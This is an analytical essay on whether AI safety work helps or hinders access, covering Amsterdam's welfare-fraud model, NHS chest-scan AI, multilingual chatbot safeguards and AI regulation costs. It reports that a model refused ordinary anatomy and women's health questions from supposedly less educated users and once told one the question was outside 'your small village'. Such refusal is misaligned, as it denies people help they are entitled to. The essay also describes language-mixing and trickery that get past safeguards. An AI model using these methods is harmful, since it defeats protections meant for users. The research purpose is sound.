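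The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to send to investigators, a job caseworkers did by hand. When caseworkers chose, more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The city took great care with the model, which weighed 15 characteristics, none of them gender, nationality or age, and was of a type whose workings people can inspect. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's national Algorithm Register, lists assessments of privacy, human rights and ethics. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council got some characteristics removed but still opposed the project, pointing out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

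The city then ran the model on past applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, which show how hard it is to judge whether a model is fair.

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
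| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Nothing to investigate, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. On that last measure, a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure tends to open a gap on another. The city chose the second row because it worried most about investigating innocent people.

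To close that gap, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. Before the change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

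In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

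The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this problem, but not the bias.

The bias may have been partly due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, a fair model could easily produce that 22% gap in a sample of this size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

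Amsterdam dropped the model because it wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, and caseworkers went back to screening by hand. The city's own tests had found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged both groups more often. It is hard to establish whether the model's biases were any larger, because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers and left nothing to compare it with.

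This is an awkward case for people who say that spending on safety makes innovation possible, because Amsterdam spent the money and has no system. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that safety is necessary but not sufficient, and the checks did stop the city from relying on a model that wasn't working. But a government that reads Wiaterek and Perlo as promising that safety work leads to adoption should know that it can also lead to a well-documented decision to abandon a system.

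### Chest scans in English hospitals

Safety checks can also delay a tool that an agency eventually adopts. In July 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, launched a £21 million programme to bring AI into chest diagnostics at 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The tools mark possible signs of disease on scans or move urgent cases up the queue. The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. By November 2024, 24 trusts were using them, and by June 2025, 43 were.

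*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, a study by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues led from University College London, followed the programme through 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. It describes the causes of delay but not how much time each one added. Its dates for three groups of hospitals allow a rough estimate.

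| Hospital group | Contract signed | Months late | First use with patients | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September 2024 | 9 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July 2024 | 7 |
| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 13 |

Across the three groups, 20 of the 29 months of delay came before anybody signed a contract. Safety played some part in this stage, because the panels choosing the tools had to judge clinical effectiveness. But Ramsay and colleagues mostly describe ordinary procurement problems. Busy clinicians had little time to read long technical bids, and some doubted that they could tell one product from another. Losing suppliers questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. In some groups, each trust had to complete its own contract.

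The other nine months cover everything after the contract. Trusts had different computer systems, so suppliers often had to connect the same tool again at each one. Staff also needed training. One group used the programme to move its hospitals onto a common imaging platform, which delayed the AI but will probably help later.

Safety checks came mainly at this stage, and they caused delay. Each trust had to approve the tool for patient safety and data protection, even though every supplier had already passed a national check on medical device rules, data protection and cybersecurity. Some of the approval committees seldom met, and many trusts couldn't or wouldn't accept paperwork in another trust's format. Approval came faster where a trust's safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the hazards.

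So safety checks probably account for less than a third of the delay in these three groups, and some of that delay came from repeating the checks. The original timetable was also partly to blame, because it allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the tool on patients, which no group came close to achieving.

It's also unclear how much patients lost by waiting. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports a randomised trial in which AI moved abnormal X-rays up the queue at five English trusts. Patients with lung cancer did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner. Eight of the ten hospital groups that Ramsay and colleagues studied had bought tools with this function. The trial didn't test whether AI helps doctors notice cancers they would otherwise miss, so the tools may still be worth having.

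### Whether public assurance speeds adoption

Hospital committees in the English programme still had to sign off on the supplier, even though every hospital could see that it had passed the national check. Supporters of assurance hope that one trusted check will spare every buyer from doing its own, but a certificate saves time only if the people responsible for an error are allowed to rely on it. Ramsay and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals that bought AI without national approval, so their study can't show whether the approval saved any time overall.

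Dutch public bodies have asked for concrete ways to test for bias, and they are unsure when the law lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity in these tests. The interior ministry is supporting a scanning tool from the government's economic forecasters and a technical standard for bias tests. These could help cautious agencies act sooner, but the ministry offers no evidence yet that they have. They might also slow down agencies that currently skip the tests, which would be part of their purpose.

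### What a failure costs and what a check costs

Amsterdam estimated that the whole Smart Check project, not just the fairness work, cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Dutch state has spent about 13,000 times as much on repairing the childcare scandal. A bias test alone might not have prevented that scandal, because it would have caught the nationality factor but left the repayment rules unchanged. But even if proper checks on a national benefit cost a hundred times what Amsterdam spent, they would be worth the money if they had a one-in-130 chance of preventing a failure of that size.

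A failure also affects what governments try afterwards. After switching off its old model, the Dutch agency went almost five years before introducing a simple replacement for housing benefit. Amsterdam's officials knew about the childcare scandal when they judged Smart Check, and they held it to a standard they had never applied to caseworkers. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now says of using AI to evaluate applicants: "We're not going to do that anymore." If a later model were fairer than the caseworkers, applicants in Amsterdam would go without it, partly because of the earlier failures.

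The checks seem to have done people little harm in these cases, mostly because the tools were less useful than their buyers had hoped. Smart Check never produced its projected savings, and sorting X-rays faster didn't speed up diagnosis. A delay of the same length would matter much more for a tool that worked.

How much checking a system needs also depends on what happens to the people it misjudges. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a system could still be biased and would still need privacy checks. But a person it picked wrongly would usually just get an unnecessary letter, so a city could reasonably start using it after a much shorter test.

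## Language gaps in safeguards and mistaken refusals

A chatbot's safeguards can mistakenly let through an answer that hurts someone or block one that would have helped. How often each error happens depends partly on which language a person writes in and how well they write it.

### Why safety training carries over imperfectly

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but do most of this training in English and rely on it to carry over to other languages. Even companies that invest in other languages tend to add the safety work later and do less of it, according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a 2026 position paper. They translate English data, employ fewer people to rate answers and test less for misuse. The problem is worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing AI.

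Researchers can look inside the models for the cause of these gaps. When a model is about to refuse, its internal activity shows a distinctive pattern. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how strongly that pattern appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the pattern produced by a harmful request was less than 10% as strong as in English. The models seemed to represent what the request was about without connecting it to refusal. However, the gaps in models' actual replies are often much smaller than these internal differences.

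Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when they mixed languages, because the models gave less weight to the words that signalled danger. Ordinary messages from users caused the same failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in low-resource and mixed languages.

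Local meanings can cause safeguards to fail even when a model is fluent in the language. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western values, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025). A filter trained on American insults would miss this use, and blocking the word entirely would also block requests for banana recipes.

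Tests written in one country can also be invalid in another. During an international test, Canadian reviewers found that a question about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* described nothing illegal in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so a model would have been right to answer it helpfully.

### The safety institutes' joint test

That question came from the largest official attempt to compare safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and six other members of their network. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and newer models have since replaced them. The full set had about 700 prompts in each of ten languages, covering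 privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. The models were worst at resisting trickery. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of these replies were acceptable for at least one model, so the gap doesn't only affect poorer countries. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, so a Kenyan ministry might gain more from choosing the better model than from adapting the other.

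The reviewers also found that automated grading hid part of the gap. In February 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reported that automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until people checked them. In Japanese, reviewers judged 111 of 800 replies to one set of questions unacceptable, but the automated grader flagged only 52 of those. Relying on the grader would have put the failure rate at 6.5% instead of 13.9%. The grader often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

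Some of the Kiswahili failures had little to do with dangerous requests. Models answered in English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Asked what to do after someone hacks a tax account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions. Kenya's reviewers graded the Kiswahili replies and wrote that part of the report, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

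These results are rough because the institutes did only one run per language, many languages had few reviewers, and the reviewers could see the automated verdicts before giving their own.

### Harmful answers and wrong answers

Smaller tests show a similar pattern, with less certainty. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts but gave five to eight in each of five other languages, from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. With so few prompts, the differences among those five languages are not meaningful, and the true English rate could be as high as 4%. An automated grader labelled the replies, and no native speakers checked its labels.

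*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) provides the main evidence against a simple rule that models are less safe in low-resource languages. It covers 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 of those configurations were *less* safe in English than in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that a model with a poor grasp of a language also gives less useful help to someone with bad intentions. Replies in low-resource languages were more uncertain, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent safety in those languages is due to incompetence and will disappear as the models improve.

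For the rural nurse, wrong answers are a bigger problem than dangerous requests. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026) describes research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides".

*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with 1,000 examples per language. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy across the models was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

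The average covers large differences between models. For the five closed models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between higher-resource languages and the lower-resource group of Thai, Swahili and Zulu was only 1.9 to 5.5 points. They scored 79% to 84% in the lower-resource group, while no open-weight model scored above 60%. Three models trained for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training alone did not close the gap. Several of the open-weight models were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a clinic that can't pay for a closed model, or can't stay online long enough to use one, may face a much larger language gap than people would expect from headlines about frontier models.

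Answering exam questions is also easier than answering patients. When ten models wrote free-form answers, 47.2% of those in Swahili and 59.7% of those in Zulu scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10.3% of those in English. Most of the problems were with medical terms and fluency. However, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in the lower-resource languages than in the others.

### Who gets refusals and poorer answers

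A model can also fail people by refusing to help. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models of that time on the same multiple-choice questions in English, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% without a biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". For some less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions about anatomy and women's health that it answered for other users.

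In this study, GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused poorer users no more often than anyone else, although people often cite it as proof that safety training makes models refuse such users. All three models were less accurate for less educated and non-native speakers on a test of common misconceptions. The biographies were artificial and sometimes close to caricature, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. However, chatbots that remember earlier conversations can learn the same facts without an introduction.

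Researchers do not appear to have repeated the experiment on current closed models, so it is unclear whether this bias remains. Other evidence suggests that outright refusals have become rare. On *HealMed*'s free-form questions, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the time in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and never in English. The newer GPT-5.4 never refused in any of the three languages. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* reports very low refusal rates for harmless requests in the areas its usage policy covers. An average over all users could still hide a higher rate for one group, and the separate classifiers that screen requests also make mistakes.

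Evidence on mistaken refusals outside English is limited. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) provides 8,400 test prompts in seven languages, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the problem as underexplored even in mid-resource European languages.

Poorer answers are better documented than refusals. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help, had a model translate them from Chinese into English of varying quality, and sent 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. Spelling mistakes did not lower the quality of the answers, but weaker vocabulary, organisation or development of ideas did. For each extra point a request scored on one of these qualities, on a four-point scale, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Going from the bottom of the four-point scale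 to the top would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

The disadvantage for each quality is modest, but a person who writes poor English is likely to be weak in several at once. Some of the disadvantage may not come from the model, because a request with less developed ideas gives any assistant less to work with. The study covers only first replies, and people can ask again.

People who write in their own language instead may also get worse answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models' answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, Claude was warmer and more affirming in Hindi and Arabic, and more often questioned assumptions and corrected details in English and Russian. This may suit local manners, but it could also mean that a Hindi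 speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine is less likely to be told it is wrong.

*Closing the AI equity gap* (Massally and Louie, 2024), a United Nations Development Programme article, suggests how safeguards could come to exclude people. Early users in rich countries flag answers they find harmful, and developers build filters from those reports. People who start using AI later inherit the filters and have no way to appeal. The developers rarely see the suppressed material again, so they don't notice the mistake. The article offers no measurements, but it explains why mistaken refusals might persist without anyone intending them.

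### Too little protection and too many refusals at once

People who receive too many refusals may still be poorly protected. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) provides the clearest test of this. It tested five open systems on hateful messages without slurs and on harmless messages that resembled hate, such as a reply quoting an insult to condemn it. Two of the systems, PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard, are recent safeguard classifiers.

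| System and language | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

PolyGuard blocked a larger share of harmless messages in Arabic than in English. It also let through a much larger share of hateful ones, so neither a stricter nor a looser setting would fix both errors.

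As the last row shows, Qwen3Guard missed more than three-quarters of the hateful messages in Hindi written in Latin script, but it also flagged fewer harmless messages there than in any other language. An auditor who counted only false positives would wrongly conclude that it treated these speakers best.

These rates do not describe everyday use, because Sabadin and colleagues tested the classifiers on harmless messages that were hard to tell from hate. Developers also built the classifiers to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. But the comparison between languages doesn't depend on the everyday rate. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that makes moderation systems.

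Chatbots, too, can both give unsafe replies and refuse harmless prompts. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) sent 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages to ten models and used GPT-4o to grade the 60,000 replies. Overall, 18.7% were unsafe and 18.4% were refusals. Many of the refusals were correct, because about two-thirds of the prompts were harmful. Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, gave unsafe replies to 45.5% of prompts and refused 61.6% of the harmless ones in Punjabi. Grok-3 did better on both counts. Overall, 1% of its replies were unsafe and 12.4% were refusals.

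The single quantity s in the model of net benefit therefore combines changes that may have different effects. Making a chatbot refuse more often may drive Punjabi speakers away, while teaching it to understand Punjabi could reduce both harm and mistaken refusals.

### What a remedy costs in each language

A ministry first needs a test, and building one takes native speakers more than computers. *IndicSafe* used 18 native speakers and reviewers for 12 languages. They checked 720 of the 6,000 translations and replaced 28, or about 4% of those checked. If the unchecked translations have the same error rate, roughly 200 faulty ones remain. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected 90,000 human evaluations to compare 30 models in ten Indian languages, an average of 300 per model in each language.

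Medical tests take more work to build. *HealMed* took 23 physicians and other medical experts two years, with two bilingual experts reviewing every translated question. The machine translations already scored above 4.7 out of 5, but the experts' corrections still shifted measured accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. For the best models, the gap between language groups was about that size. A test that uses uncorrected machine translations can therefore identify a bad model, but it can't reliably rank the good ones.

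Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, testing about 200 cases per language will usually reveal a language with an error rate of 20%, and about 800 will usually reveal one with 15%. A ministry has to test harmful and harmless questions separately, so it needs about 400 or 1,600 cases per language in total. If the ten nurses in the earlier example each took three minutes to grade a reply, they could finish 400 replies in two hours, or 1,600 in a working day. Writing good questions would take longer, and the nurses would have to grade again when the supplier changed the model.

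Small tests also produce false alarms. If ten languages had the same true error rate of 10% and each were tested on 100 cases, the best and worst results would still differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. Headlines about the "worst-served language" are therefore often unreliable.

Fixing the model is a separate task, and Banerjee and colleagues describe three fairly cheap ways to do it, drawn from their own earlier studies:

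- They find the small parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjust only those, about 3% of its parameters. This made open-weight models safer in all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while preserving general ability.
- For mixed speech, they correct the model when it neglects the words that signal danger. This recovered about 80% of the safety lost to mixing languages.
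- They train models on the judgements of local people about which answers are offensive or unfair. This substantially reduced culturally harmful answers and often improved the rest.

These results are promising, but if the 80% figure applies to the averages reported earlier, harmful requests in mixed speech would still succeed about 21% of the time, down from 69% but more than twice the English rate. Banerjee and colleagues also don't report financial costs or rates of mistaken refusals. A model that refused more of everything would look safer on their tests of harmful requests, and the tests of general ability might not reveal how often it refused legitimate requests, such as those from a worried parent.

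In another of their studies, factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company that repairs a dangerous medical error in English may therefore have to pay to repair it again in each language, and to check each time that the repair worked. A clinic using a closed model cannot make these repairs itself because it has no access to the model's parameters.

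### Whether this work widens useful access

There is fairly good evidence, at least from laboratory tests of open-weight models, that safety work in a language can reduce harmful answers. The evidence is much weaker that it attracts more users or helps existing users more. None of these studies counted how many people started using an improved system, kept using it or were harmed less.

It's also hard to say which improvements count as safety. The best closed models nearly eliminated the language gap in *HealMed*, and refusals fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, as supporters of safety investment would hope. But the newer models are better at almost everything, so either result could come from more training text in Swahili and Zulu rather than work on safeguards. Microsoft's suggestion that better performance in Asian languages sped up adoption in Asia is ambiguous in the same way. Teaching a system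 the Tigrinya word for antibiotics makes it both safer and more capable. The case that safety widens useful access is strong if such work counts as safety investment, but mostly untested if only safeguards count.

General progress in safeguard models doesn't close every language gap either. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system would rank a hateful message above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average in nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the larger one, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script. PolyGuard did no better in those two, even though its training data included both languages. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure, so the task is possible.

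A ministry can act on this before anyone runs the missing trials. Its contract should set separate limits for each language on harmful answers and on the share of harmless questions that the model refuses or answers badly.

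## The argument that safety requirements restrict access

A small company that wanted to sell the rural clinic a chatbot in the patients' language would have to meet whatever safety requirements its government sets. People who hold the access position expect patients to lose by this, for four reasons:

- Requirements add fixed costs, such as documentation and internal checks, which are about the same however many customers the supplier has.
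- Fixed costs fall hardest on small suppliers and small markets.
- Approval takes time, and people go without the product while they wait.
- A poor state that pays for safety has less money for connections, computers and training.

Only the claim about state budgets applies to safety investment as well as requirements.

### Who makes the argument

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early and influential version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposed proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator who wants to guarantee safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only narrow services built on it, such as ChatGPT. The few companies with full access would then have a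 large advantage, and could use their models to build better ones. Howard thinks the resulting concentration of power could destroy the society that licensing was supposed to protect.

He supports rules for high-risk uses, including medicine, and rules that make companies disclose what they have connected AI to. He would probably not object to a test for the clinic's chatbot. He objects to rules on training, because in his view "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" until somebody uses the result. This is hard to reconcile with his own warning that thieves can easily copy a model. If they can, building a dangerous model creates a risk before anyone has approved a use for it.

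Howard's argument is more about power than cost. For companies in poorer countries, the cost of training a frontier model is a bigger obstacle than licences. Howard himself put that cost at around $100 million in 2023.

More recent versions of this argument are mostly about cost, and many come from Europe. When the European Commission proposed softening the EU's AI Act in November 2025, its economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, spoke of "a more favourable business environment for European companies" (Eunews, 2025). The German AI Association complains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* of "disproportionate regulatory burdens" on start-ups and smaller firms. In the legal critique *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulation and calls the changes it eventually made "more cosmetic than real".

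These critics want European companies to be able to compete, which is a separate issue from whether a clinic in a poor country can use a chatbot. African leaders are more likely to talk about being left behind. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

### What compliance is likely to cost

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. Cost estimates for those duties vary widely, although several are based on the same study. The think tank CEPS carried out that study for the Commission with two consultancies, and summarises it in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A supplier of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning a documented set of internal procedures for testing and monitoring its product. CEPS estimated that setting one up from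 scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it €71,400 a year.

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives the most famous estimate of the Act's cost to the whole European economy. It also predicts that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. According to CEPS, Mueller took CEPS's estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and probably applied it to all AI investment in Europe. But the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total. The same calculation for that 10% gives about €3 billion over five years. Even this is too high, because the full 17% applies only to a company that does none of the required work already.

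Mueller defends the larger figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that it accounts for quality management systems. Commission staff reply that most companies making AI already have such systems. Mueller also says, correctly, that the debate depends on how many AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% to count, which by the same method would give a figure between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

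Mueller's estimate for a single small firm is more credible. He put the cost at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of the annual profits of a business with a €10 million turnover. He seems to have added a year of maintenance to CEPS's highest set-up cost. From the second year, maintenance alone would take about 7% of the same profits, which is a burden but not a reason to close. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives higher figures for a 50-person firm making AI for industrial products, with costs of €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

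So safety requirements do add fixed costs, and those costs are higher per user in small markets. A cost of €400,000 comes to 2 cents a user for a chatbot with 20 million users and €2 a user for one with 200,000. In the earlier example of a health ministry's budget, it cost $5 to reach each user, so an extra €2 would matter a great deal. A company might reasonably decide to serve Swahili speakers but not speakers of the smaller language.

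All of these numbers are forecasts, and people on both sides misuse them. The German AI Association cites projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 to show how heavy the burden on AI companies is, but in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), that figure covers a whole package of changes to digital law. Eunews reports a separate estimate that lighter AI Act duties would save smaller companies at least €225 million a year, or about €900 million over four years.

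### Laws that spare small developers

A legislature can avoid much of this problem by limiting who has to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The rest still have to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. If a company above that threshold spent as much on compliance as Mueller's small firm, it would spend less than a thousandth of its revenue.

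Neither law makes a developer wait for a licence, so neither does what Howard feared. Both also put the duty on the company that builds the general model, which avoids the problem Laufer and colleagues warned about, where a weak rule for the specialist alone lets the developer do less about safety. Customers in poorer countries could still lose out if a large developer raised its prices or held a model back because of these laws, but the laws give it little reason to do either.

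Size thresholds work less well for medical uses of AI. A small company's chatbot can get a dose wrong just as easily as a large company's, and has probably had less testing. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies might build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, but not to which might harm a patient. The AI Act therefore regulates systems mainly by their intended use, so it covers small suppliers that the American laws leave out.

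For those suppliers, help with the cost makes more sense than an exemption. In the consultations behind the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), many small firms asked for guidance, support tools and subsidised assessments, "rather than legal changes necessarily". Firms that reply to consultations are not a representative sample, but they are probably the ones most eager to get rid of the rules. Tsoy's model also supports helping with the cost, since subsidies in the model raise both safety and profits.

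### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on small companies. The closest thing to an experiment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to protect personal data and, in many cases, to get consent for using it. Violations can bring fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

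In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Some of the apps that were never released would have succeeded, because developers can't predict which apps people will like. Using an economic model based on these results, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run.

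Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, two computer scientists at Oxford, think Google caused most of the disappearances. In late 2017 the company announced that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on such a scale in the store's ten years, and it was also getting better at catching copies and other junk. In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), they point out that the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop, losing about 8% of its apps before the law and 10% over the quarters that followed. Downloads from Google's store rose by 16% between late 2017 and late 2018.

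This objection is damaging, and it also affects the estimate of consumers' losses, because stricter screening by Google could also explain why fewer new apps arrived. But the law evidently did lead developers to remove some apps. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer. Still, we can't tell how much of the figure of a third is due to the law and how much to Google's purge.

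Studies of investment have a better comparison group. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports Jia, Jin and Wagman's finding that European technology start-ups got 26.1% fewer investment deals a month relative to American ones. The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that depended most on data. This fits the claim that small suppliers suffer most, although the effects were largest in the first six months.

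The comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America. Suppose each has 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but now has 18% fewer than America. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this happened. Deals in Europe led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in America. Deals led by European investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. However, the earlier study found similar losses when it compared Europe with the rest of the world.

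Howard's worry about concentration also has some support, at least in the short run. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and traffic statistics. The published version of their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports that in the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these companies fell by 15% for EU residents and concentration among them rose by 17%. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

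Like GDPR, AI safety rules create uncertainty, and small firms often have to wait to see how the large platforms interpret a new rule before they know what it will cost them. But AI safety rules would probably shrink the whole market less than GDPR did. GDPR applied to almost any company with European customers' data, whatever its size, and it reduced advertising revenue as well as adding paperwork. The AI Act's main duties apply to perhaps a tenth of AI systems, and SB 53 applies to a handful of companies. A small firm in the high-risk category could still be hit harder.

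GDPR also shows how a rich region's rule might affect people elsewhere. Kollnig and Binns cite figures that put India's downloads from Google's store in 2019 at over five billion, about four times the US total. If GDPR caused apps to disappear from the store, Indians lost apps because of a law that gave them no rights. Kollnig and Binns, however, argue that a European law is unlikely to have had such an effect, because most of the store's users and revenue are outside Europe.

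It's also not clear that the law protected users much. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), an earlier study that Kollnig also worked on, found that the number of tracking services in apps had not changed massively and that compliance was limited. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, but partly because of a trend that began before the law. In the model of net benefit, a rule like this can lower A, the number of users, while hardly reducing h, the harm to each.

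### Waiting for approval

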